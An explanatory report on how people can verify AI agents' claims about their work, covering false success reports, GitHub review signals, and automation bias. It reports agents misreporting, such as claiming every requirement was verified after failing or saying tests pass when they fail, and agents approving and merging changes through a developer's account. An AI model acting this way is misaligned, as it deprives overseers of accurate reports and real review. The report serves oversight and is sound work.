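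Sometimes the transcript is misleading. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) added faults to copies of familiar kinds of website. In 504 runs by six agents, the site confirmed a change that it had not saved, and the agents failed 70% of these runs. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received the false confirmation and reported the job finished without opening the order's status page. Its report matched its transcript, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Catching it required reloading the page and reading what the site had stored.

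Across all the kinds of fault, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Real websites break less often than the ones in this test, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. An agent that ends a run also isn't always claiming success, since it can stop and explain that it got stuck.

### When the agent writes its own test

Work can fail even when the agent reports having tested it, though such a report sounds more convincing than a bare "done". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, reviewed every failure by one agent on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent, the model Kimi K3 running in the openJiuwen framework, failed 45 of 63 tasks. It wrote a final report for 35 of those failures, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement.

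The other 18 tasks succeeded. Even if all 18 reports ended with the same statement, it was true in only 18 of the 53 reports that made it, or 34%. The overall success rate was 29%, so the statement added very little information about whether a task had succeeded. These figures come from one model in one framework, with one run per task.

The agent had to invent its own tests, because the tasks didn't include the ones the graders would use. One task was to build a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. The agent's repairs greatly reduced the mismatch. It then compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, got a mismatch of zero, and reported a pixel-perfect match. The graders found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. When the framework prompted the agent to check its work again, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison. Another run,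 using the same model in a different framework, removed the remaining defect and passed.

In three other failures, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something outside the work, such as a bug in its own test. Each time, the item it dismissed later failed the graders' tests.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared an agent's verdicts on its own work with checks it couldn't influence. The agent repeatedly edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program on a network the agent couldn't reach simulated the visitors and counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the number of sign-ups stayed flat or fell.

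The researchers also varied who decided whether to keep a change:

| Who decided | Accepted changes that didn't help | Sign-ups at the best point | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The count of sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row is zero by definition, because that rule kept a change only if the count rose. The judge in the middle row could read the whole site, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change without evidence for it. It still accepted many changes that reduced sign-ups, and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Its reasons were sensible by the usual rules of web design, but nothing it could read showed how these visitors would react.

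In a second task, success was visible in the site's pages, which needed an email field, exactly three steps and so on. The same judge accepted no useless changes in this task, while the agent's own verdicts were wrong half the time. An AI judge may therefore be adequate for checking that a report has all the required columns, but much less so for checking that the orders in it are real. The study is a small draft pilot with one agent model and three repetitions of each arrangement, so the exact percentages could easily change.

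### Checking a report claim by claim

The employee can check the agent's report on the rejected orders in four steps.

1. **List the claims.** She splits the report into statements that could be true or false on their own. The agent went through all 30 logs. It found 212 rejected orders. It checked every address. Words such as "all" and "every" deserve a line each, and so do vague verbs. In one OverclaimBench run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after touching 21 of them. She should write down what "checked every address" would have to mean before she looks for evidence. A list made from the report can't include anything the agent left out.

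2. **Match each claim about the work to the activity record.** For "all 30 logs", she looks for output containing lines from each log. A list of the file names isn't enough. Spot checks work well for large gaps but badly for smaller ones. In the release check where Opus 5 skipped 46 of 221 modules, five files picked at random would all have been ones it had touched 31% of the time, and ten files 9% of the time. A short script that compares the list of logs with the ones in the record covers all 30 at once. If subagents did some of the reading, she needs their records too, which the agent's software may store separately. Another company's agent may not give her any record, in which case she can't test claims about its work and should treat them as unverified. Even a perfect match shows only that the text reached the agent. It may have misread the text, or relied on a confirmation that was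 false.

3. **Run a state check.** A state check is a test of the system or the deliverable itself, independent of the agent's report. She searches the shop's database for rejected orders in September and compares the total with 212, then opens a few orders to see whether the form really turned them away over a postcode. She should write the test herself or take it from the original request, since the agent's own test may contain the agent's own mistake. The result is only as good as what she measures. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed the step in which visitors confirmed their email address. The count of sign-ups rose and the rule accepted the change, although the judge had objected that the extra sign-ups were unverified. A check on the requested result can also miss damage elsewhere. In 18% of the classified failures among Yin and colleagues' six main agents, the agent had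 made every required change but had normally altered something it should have left alone as well. And a correct total doesn't prove that the agent looked at every address.

4. **Look for omissions.** She goes back to her request, without the report in front of her, and lists what a complete answer would need: every day of the month, orders from phones as well as computers, customers who have since reordered. Anything on her list that appears in neither the report nor the record is a possible gap. If the agent admitted a gap, she has to decide who will fill it, because in OverclaimBench the reports with admissions were also the ones that missed the most defects. This step depends on her knowing what to ask for. If the shop keeps its telephone orders in a second database that she has never heard of, the gap won't be on her list either, and she would need a reviewer who knows the system better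 than she does.

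## What a ready-for-review signal shows, and how to tell whether anyone checked

If the employee can't judge the postcode repair herself, she needs a colleague to read it, and the colleague has to know that it is ready. On GitHub, she can signal this by requesting a review, marking a draft pull request as ready, or just opening a new pull request, which appears in the list. Later, she can look on the pull request's page for evidence that somebody read it.

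### What sets off the signal

Copilot asks the delegator for a review when it stops working, whether or not the project's tests would pass. According to GitHub, the employee can also mention Copilot in a comment on a colleague's pull request. The agent then opens a second pull request on top of the first and requests her review of it. Merging the second adds the agent's changes only to the colleague's branch, so the shop's form won't change until somebody merges the first one too.

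Other agents may have no separate signal. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of a repair that Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, made to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin's account opened a pull request with the claim that it cut a slow calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later, one of the project's maintainers suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test. Just over an hour after the pull request was opened, a second maintainer approved the change and the first merged it. Nobody reported measuring the speed again.

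The third example is Claude Code at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes software for credit analysts. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes how he and two engineers ran it there. Their agents had no GitHub accounts and opened pull requests from the developers' accounts. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents may use a developer's account or one that identifies them.

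| | Copilot | Devin at Cal.com | Claude Code at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What invites a reader | A request for review when the agent finishes | A new pull request from Devin's account | A new pull request from a developer's account |
| Who marks it ready | Someone with write permission, if it is still a draft | No separate step | No separate step |
| Tests by then | Perhaps the agent's own; the project's may be waiting for a person to start them | The description reports the agent's own measurement | Perhaps none; the required test has to pass before a merge into the main branch |
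| Who should review | The delegator | A maintainer | Anyone whose account didn't open the pull request |

Copilot's request shows that the agent has stopped working and is asking for a review. The other two signals show slightly less, since an agent can open a pull request and keep working. Manji points out that at Bashi AI, the time from opening a pull request to its first approval includes time spent writing the code. None of the three signals shows that the project's own tests have passed or that anyone has started reviewing the work.

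An agent's explicit statement that the tests pass isn't much safer to rely on. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a developer who asked Copilot to convert a set of interface tests. The first version failed the project's automatic checks. Copilot submitted another and wrote that all tests were now passing, but they were still failing. After several more attempts the tests passed, and the developer accepted the change although two other checks were still failing.

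### Reading the record in order

Suppose the employee comes back from holiday and finds that somebody has merged the postcode repair. The page shows a green tick, a few comments and an approval. She can work out how much these show by going through them in the order they should have happened.

She starts with the tests. Each test run belongs to one version of the code, so she needs the run on the last version before the merge, which should have passed by then. She checks the test's own result because a summary can be wrong. On 1 October 2026, a script at Bashi AI merged four pull requests after reading a combined status instead of the required test's result. The team's log listed all four as passing, but three had failed the test, and on the fourth it had not started. A test can also change while its name stays the same. Bashi's required check was always called "test", but the team split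 it into several jobs on 7 October and the next day added a security test that ran only after merges.

A page without any red crosses can also mean that no checks ran. Cynthia and colleagues looked at 6,819 agent pull requests that developers had accepted in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The most experienced fifth or so of the developers accepted 11.2% of theirs without running any checks, and the rest accepted 19.1%, which comes to about 18% overall. Some of these projects may have no automatic checks, and a spelling correction hardly needs them.

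Next she looks at the list of people the agent or her colleagues asked to review the change. Anyone on it may have ignored the request. Copilot asks the person who delegated the work to review it, so her own name is on the list, even though she was on holiday and her approval wouldn't have counted.

She has to read the comments more carefully to see who wrote each one and whether it is about the code. "@copilot fix the failing test" is an instruction to the agent. "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", takes a second to type. AI reviewers can fill a page with comments without any person taking part. The team behind Django, a widely used framework for building websites, turned automated reviews off. The team explained in *(Disabled) Automated reviews in the Django repo* that such comments can create "a sense of activity" without reflecting the project's conventions or history, and that people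 then have to sort through them.

An approval also applies only to the version that was approved. On Bashi's main branch, GitHub automatically dismissed approvals when the code later changed. It did this 106 times in under three weeks, on a quarter of the pull requests. Dismissed approvals stay visible in the history, so counting every approval there gives too high a total.

On other branches, nothing dismissed outdated approvals. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi merged seven linked pull requests into the branches below them in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six of the seven went in with approvals for earlier versions. A reader who looked only for the word "approved" would not have noticed. The tests on the new versions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges and all passed, and an engineer approved the combined change again before it reached the main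 branch.

The employee should also read the text of the approval. One of Bashi's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone had met the condition.

Finally, she checks who merged the change. GitHub names the account but doesn't show whether a person or a program used it, or on whose instruction. Manji's account made 317 of the 332 merges in Bashi's last three weeks of records, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot. He traced 310 of the 317 to agents' commands or scripts. GitHub also shows only the project's current rules, which may differ from those in force when the change was merged. Bashi had suspended its approval rule for some earlier merges.

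Some projects let software merge agents' requests without a person deciding at that point. Projects tend to do this for all of their agents' requests or for none, and mature projects mostly do it for none. Requests merged this way are usually small. Maintainers auto-merge agents' requests more often than people's, but they are more cautious when an agent deletes existing code. For an automatic merge, the employee would have to find out who set up the rule and what it requires.

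It also matters whether the same account opened and merged the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that this was so for 77.5% of merged agent requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. When a programmer merges his own code, perhaps nobody else has looked at it. But if an agent opened the request from its delegator's account, a match may mean either that the delegator read and accepted the agent's work or that the agent merged the request itself.

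### When an agent uses a person's account

Bashi's records show that an approval from a person's account can come from an agent. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved every change. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into its main branch, again excluding the dependency bot's, had a passing test and such an approval for the final version. But for 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from Manji's account, and the saved transcripts show that an agent had submitted all 71. In 57 of these merges, the code also carried marks showing that an agent had worked on it. On GitHub, these looked like changes that one colleague had made and another had approved.

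A person may still have made the decision. Manji writes that he made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and left others to agents he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now say who decided on any of the 71.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their computers, but he asked them how they worked. One said that AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within about ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Detailed comments used to suggest that somebody had spent time on the code, but their length is poor evidence of that if an agent may have drafted them.

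Bashi is one startup with three engineers, and Manji directed most of the agents he was studying, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies. But an agent can approve work under a person's name wherever agents use people's logins, and GitHub's page would look just as normal. Manji identified these approvals only by matching them to commands in the transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days. An employee who wonders about an approval can ask the person behind the account, ideally before the transcript is deleted.

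AI reviewers can also approve openly. Manji cites GitHub's 1 September 2026 announcement that Copilot's reviewing feature can now submit approvals that count toward a project's required number. The account name shows that an AI gave the approval, but someone who reads only the word "approved" will miss this.

### How often a person appears in the record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted who had left reviews on 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They also compared agent requests with human-written ones within the projects that had both in their sample, after removing 1,044 requests from the human group because agents or bots had written them.

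| Who left a review | All agent requests (33,596) | Agent requests in the shared projects (9,616) | Human-written requests in the shared projects (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any human participation** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

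In the shared projects, people took part in about 30% of the requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. The low overall figure in the first column, which suggests that people rarely look at agents' work, comes from the remaining projects. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 agent requests in those projects, of which 74% had no recorded review and 10% had any human participation. Many of these may belong to people who work alone and have nobody to ask for a review. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size of the requests or the way each project works, so the figures don't show that people skip a review because an agent wrote the code.

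However, people took part differently. The researchers sorted human comments using text rules, which agreed with manual labels for 96.5% of a sample of 800. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automatic tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent requests and 74 per 100 human-written requests. Those totals still include remarks like "LGTM" and "thanks". A request whose only human comment told the agent to try again also counts toward the 30%.

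Whether the 22.7% that only AI agents reviewed is a problem depends on what one thinks review is for. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that an agent's sign-off is enough for most changes, such as bug fixes and small features, and that requiring more is a waste. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible. His argument depends on how good the automatic checks are, and he wants every change to come with test and security scan results and an account of the agent's reasoning. The 61.4% with no recorded review may have had passing tests, which Duma and colleagues didn't count, but they had no comment from any reviewer, human or AI.

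### Readings that leave no trace

Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer can read a pull request without leaving a comment. They counted every request without comments as unreviewed, including any that somebody approved without comment. The share that nobody read must therefore be lower than 61.4%, but their data can't show how much lower.

There is some evidence that people often decide without saying why. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found no visible reason for 33.1% of them. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of the rejected agent pull requests that tried to speed up software. Someone who closes a request without comment may well have read it, but may also just have been clearing out old requests.

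Silence is even more common when a pull request is merged. Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged requests. In 288 (79.1%), they saw no feedback that led to a revision and no changes by the reviewer. This was true of 165 of the 167 from Codex. A maintainer who reads a good change carefully and merges it leaves the same record as one who merges it unread. A delegator may also have read the code before the pull request existed, since Copilot can leave its changes on a branch until the delegator asks for a pull request.

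These silent readers would have to have read many requests to change the overall picture. People left no trace on 28,246 of the 33,596 requests. For even half of all the requests to have had a human reader, people would have to have silently read about 41% of those 28,246. That is possible, especially in projects where the person who gave the agent the task also merges the result.

The human share could also be too high, because Duma and colleagues looked for automated accounts by their usernames and then checked them by hand. This would catch a bot with an obvious name, but not an agent posting from a developer's account, as at Bashi. Duma's requests are mostly from 2025, and nobody knows how often agents posted from developers' accounts then.

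A missing review also matters more for an agent's request than for a person's, because a colleague who merges their own repair without review has at least seen the code, while nobody may have seen the agent's. When the employee finds an empty review record, she can ask whoever merged the change what they looked at. If they say they typed a postcode with a space into the form and it went through, she learns more than she would from an approval.

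### One person for each request

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) seems to contradict these figures. It covers 25,264 requests from the same collection, all opened between May and July 2025 by Copilot, Codex or Claude Code. According to its counts, one person both reviewed the request and added code to it in 19,488 cases (77.1%, although the paper's text gives 78.9%). In another 2,476 cases (9.8%), one person reviewed the request without adding code. Almost nine in ten requests therefore had exactly one human reviewer.

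Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 requests. Even if all were in Raida's sample, they would make up 21% of it. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. Raida also counted people who had only merged or closed a request, so at least 16,000 of the single "reviewers" may have done nothing that Duma and colleagues would have counted as a review.

The figure for people who added code also looks too high. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers had changed the agent's code in about 24% of the requests they accepted, and Peralta and colleagues found changes by reviewers in only 7.7% of theirs. Raida tried to remove agents' contributions by looking for names such as "codex" and "claude", but this method would count any work an agent saved under the developer's name as the developer's own.

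Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes the typical case as one where a developer reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing and merges it. Some developers surely do this, but the data show only that one human account was involved.

Raida told Help Net Security that most requests still had a single reviewer even in small teams with more than 30 agent requests in the three months. Projects merged 81.2% of the requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't show that a second reader makes no difference, because the first group was mostly new features and the second mostly repairs.

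A single reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. She can notice that the agent misunderstood her, but she is less likely to notice a mistake in her own request. If the employee had asked for a form that accepts only postcodes with a space, the agent might have built one. She would have tested it with "SW1A 1AA", seen it work and merged it, and customers who typed "SW1A1AA" would have discovered the problem.

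## How much an approval shows about the checking behind it

Suppose the employee learns that a colleague approved the postcode repair himself, with no agent acting for him. She still doesn't know whether he spent half an hour typing postcodes into the form or glanced at a short change and clicked the button. The best evidence about such decisions comes from people who later tested the accepted work.

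### Thirty merged fixes, run again

Qi and colleagues did this for changes meant to make software faster. A claim about speed is easy to test because anyone can time the software before and after the change. They took 30 merged fixes by coding agents, rebuilt each project with and without the fix, and ran the same operation 12 times on each version at each of three input sizes. They counted a fix as successful if it cut the operation's median time by at least 5%, the cut was larger than chance could explain, and it reached any figure given in the fix's description.

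| Result with the largest input | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 18 |
| Faster, but short of the claimed figure | 3 |
| No gain of at least 5% | 6 |
| Slower than before | 3 |

Only ten of the descriptions gave a figure, and four of those ten fixes reached it.

The researchers also generated new tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' outputs. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new version behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In ten of those, it failed or gave a different output on inputs the code was supposed to handle. One fix was meant to speed up how a Java library finds keys in a list. It was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's example and 4.8 times faster on 600, but it missed a key when keys had been added in descending order. Another fix changed a limit on how often clients could call a service, and the service let a blocked client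 through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

A reviewer would rarely have spotted a problem from the fixes' own tests. Qi and colleagues could run these tests on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those the tests passed even without the fix, so passing them didn't show that the fix worked. In the shop, this would be like testing the repaired form with "SW1A1AA", which the broken form already accepted.

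These 30 fixes aren't typical of agents' work. The researchers started with 216 merged performance fixes that changed a test file and kept those they could build and run without a network, a database or a user interface. That favors small, self-contained fixes whose gains vanish easily, so nine failures in 30 may overstate the usual failure rate.

Fixes can also be merged without approval. Only 28% of the merged fixes in the researchers' larger collection had an approval from an account other than the one that opened the request. If the sample was similar, about eight of the 30 had one, and Qi and colleagues don't give separate results for those. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a merge proves little, but weaker evidence about approvals by a second person.

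Many of the other merges were very quick. Developers merged 306 fixes that their own agents had opened from the developers' accounts, 209 of them within an hour. Of those 209, 97% have no written comment from a person. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js took four minutes to merge a 19-line fix by Codex. The fix was supposed to save a calculation for reuse, but the code never filled in one of the values it checked, so the library kept repeating the calculation for decoded audio.

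Qi and colleagues also tested 23 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement, and only six of the claims held up. The researchers chose and measured these fixes differently from the first group, and they warn that comparing this result with the 18 out of 30 can't show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad.

### The same two lines, ignored and then approved

Approvals also depend on whether an agent or a person makes the request. Qi and colleagues compared agents' requests with people's in five projects that had many of both. They included all requests opened from January to June 2025 except those from other bots.

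| | Agents' requests (1,059) | People's requests (953) |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Somebody else approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if somebody else had approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if nobody else had approved | 12% | 61% |

The lower approval rate for agents could mean that reviewers were stricter with agents or paid them less attention. One pair of requests at crewAI, a project for building AI agents, fits the second explanation. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated some text. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a comment written by AI agents. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

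The code was the same both times, so the missing approval on the first request wasn't evidence of a fault. Seven minutes is plenty of time to read a two-line deletion, so the second approval may have been careful.

At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, the pattern was reversed. Other people approved 72 of 169 agent requests but only 17 of 162 human ones. The developers mostly merged their own work without waiting for approval, so an approval rate partly reflects who needs permission to merge. The 89% in the table also overstates human attention. In 162 of crewAI's agent requests, the AI-written comment was the only one from another account, and without those requests the share falls to about 74%. Nearly all the agent requests came from Devin, so results for other agents may differ.

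In the researchers' larger collection, the share of earlier agent requests a project had merged predicted whether it would merge a fix better than anything they could measure about the fix. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests merged 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. A team can reasonably trust an agent whose record reflects good work, but this record counts merges, including unchecked ones. Each unchecked merge therefore makes the agent look more reliable, and the team's confidence can grow without anyone having tested the agent's work.

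### Why careful people miss errors

Psychologists were studying this kind of trust long before coding agents existed. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* describes automation bias as over-reliance on a system, which leads a doctor to stop questioning its results. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews the experiments. It distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It also describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because other tasks compete for their attention.

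They explained both bias and complacency through attention. A reviewer with his own work to finish has to decide, mostly without thinking about it, where to look next. If the agent's last 30 changes were fine, reading the thirty-first closely will probably turn up nothing and will certainly take time from his own work. Skipping the check usually has no visible consequences, and when he does miss a fault, he may not hear about it for weeks.

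Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. A reviewer who is told to be careful still has the same number of changes to review, the same deadline and the same long run of harmless results.

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on a similar task in 2025. According to PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary-care doctors each answered 18 simulated patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors.

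According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. The figures probably varied across the four faulty drafts. If so, seven to nine doctors sent each one unchanged, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore only weak evidence that somebody checked it. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

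The study was small, no real patients were waiting for answers, and these figures don't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves. Doctors in live trials seem to have been warier. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the AI drafts they were offered and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 real replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

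But time and editing don't show how many errors got through. These early drafts also needed so much work that doctors had an obvious reason to read them. Better drafts would remove that reason, and their rare errors may be harder to catch than the common ones in poor drafts.

Something similar may be happening in code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yu and others in which the same reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on less of it. Complacency could explain this, but so could reviewers noticing that the agents had improved.

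### Twice as many requests at one company

If the attention explanation is right, review should get thinner as the amount of work grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the amount of work grew quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

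| | Baseline | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle on average. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many requests without comment as before.

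Meanwhile, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

One reading is that review held up. Reviewers didn't write fewer comments in total. Based on the table's percentages and the growth in volume, about 65 requests drew a written comment at the end for every 39 that did at the start. Reviewers may have learned which changes needed their attention and let the rest through, with AI reviewers catching some of the faults. If human reviewers had been letting much more bad code through, developers should have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging an AI-written request, and they take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

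The same arithmetic can also support a more pessimistic reading. For every 61 requests with no written comment from a reviewer at the start, there were about 245 at the end. Merge and revert rates can't show how closely anyone read those 245. Reviewers decide what gets merged, so the merge rate stays high if they become lenient. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it.

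A revert rate can stay steady even if reviewers stop reading the changes. Suppose 4 in 100 changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of them, and developers later revert one in four of the faulty changes that get through. Developers then revert about one change in 200. Now suppose the agents improve, so that only 2 in 100 changes are faulty, but reviewers stop reading and catch neither. The same number of faulty changes get through, so the revert rate is still about one in 200, and the company's figures are consistent with both cases.

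But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a typical approval without comment covered more code.

Reviewers outside this company are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in merged requests that a person had reviewed, and found a decline that also held among the 332 most consistently active projects. Each line now comes with less evidence that someone read it, though this doesn't prove that people read less, since AI-written code may be wordier or need fewer corrections.

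### The case for light review

Some developers think this is as it should be. Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' blog posts and forum threads about code review. One position they describe is that people may no longer need to review code at all, because AI reviewers or the agent's own checks can do it. Monperrus similarly argues for letting an agent sign off on most changes.

People who favor accepting most changes without human review argue that most changes are small and can do only limited harm. They say good automatic tests catch the faults that matter and, unlike human reviewers, run the same way every time. If a fault does get through, developers can undo the change in minutes. In their view, holding up 100 good changes so that a busy person can glance at each is worse than having to repair the few bad ones. They also argue that the careful human review their critics want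 to protect was never very common.

The last point is largely right. At He's company, people were already approving about half of all requests without comment before the target. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 14% of merged human-written requests in their sample of public projects had no human review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites older research showing that most defects reviewers find make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what it visibly does. A team with good tests might therefore lose less protection against failures than it fears.

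The claim that repairs take little effort can be tested. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett looked for later repairs to agents' merged pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. They started with fixes that developers or agents merged within 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. Many such fixes are unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers used an AI model, which they had checked against human labels, to pick out those that repaired a problem the earlier change had introduced.

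Of 4,505 merged agent requests, 22.9% had a possible fix within 30 days, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Over a shared period, 3.68% of agents' requests and 2.34% of people's had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived within a week, and the agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of them.

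These figures strengthen the case for light review. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes, or about 33 hours for 100 changes. If 4.5 of the 100 would need a repair and the reviews would catch half of those, avoiding each repair takes about 15 hours of review. That is worth doing to prevent a fault that charges customers twice, but for a misaligned button on the order form, waiting for a complaint takes less work.

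But the 4.5% includes only faults that somebody noticed and repaired in a separate request within a month. Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged fixes for faults and found that 10 misbehaved on inputs they should have handled. They mention a later repair for only one of the ten. The two samples can't be compared directly, because the 30 were all performance fixes that suited the test, but the gap suggests that a low repair rate can coexist with many undiscovered faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' main comparison also doesn't separate requests that people reviewed from those they didn't, so it can't show what review prevented.

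The other conditions don't hold as reliably as they must for the argument to work. Small changes limit the damage, and a 19-line fix that does nothing harms hardly anyone, even if it's merged in four minutes. But AI-written requests at He's company were larger than the rest, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41. Tests check only the inputs somebody thought of. In Qi's 30 fixes, the pull requests' own tests ran a median of 89% of the changed lines that mattered for speed, but didn't include any of the inputs on which the ten fixes went wrong.

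Reverting code is easy, but undoing its effects is often hard. If the repaired order form dropped the last letter of every postcode for a week, the developers could restore the old form in a minute, but that week's orders would still be missing those letters.

Light review also makes sense only if somebody picks the right changes for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anybody else. Requests from developers with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Reviewers choosing by risk would probably give requests from developers with little ownership more time and scrutiny.

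Farrag cites two older studies of human-written code. One linked low review coverage to more defects after release, and the other found a strong link between such defects and reviewers who lacked expertise in the part of the code they reviewed. These are correlations, and neither study involved agents, but they suggest that it matters who approves a change as well as whether anyone does.

### What practitioners ask for

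Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that few considered AI authorship reason enough to reject a change. Respondents were more willing to put effort into a review when the change had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing automatic tests, a contributor who answered questions, and somebody who would maintain the code once it was merged.

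Supporters of light review would agree with the respondents about the limited scope. But the respondents, unlike those supporters, didn't think tests were enough and wanted a person to stay responsible. The survey covers only what people say they would do, and the same respondents may click "approve" without checking when they have 40 requests waiting.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the practitioners' writing that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and on how a team organizes the work. They offer this as a theory for others to test, because their sources include vendors and enthusiastic early users, and because AI models did much of the sorting.

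In their own figures from public projects, however, human review became more common. The share of merged agent requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the level for human-written requests. At He's company, human review became rarer over much the same period. Public projects may have grown more careful as agents became ordinary contributors, while developers at the company had a numerical target to meet, which gave them a reason to get requests through quickly. The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review was more common for agents' requests than for people's when they counted the developer who had started the agent as a reviewer, and less common when they counted that developer as the author.

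### AI reviewers

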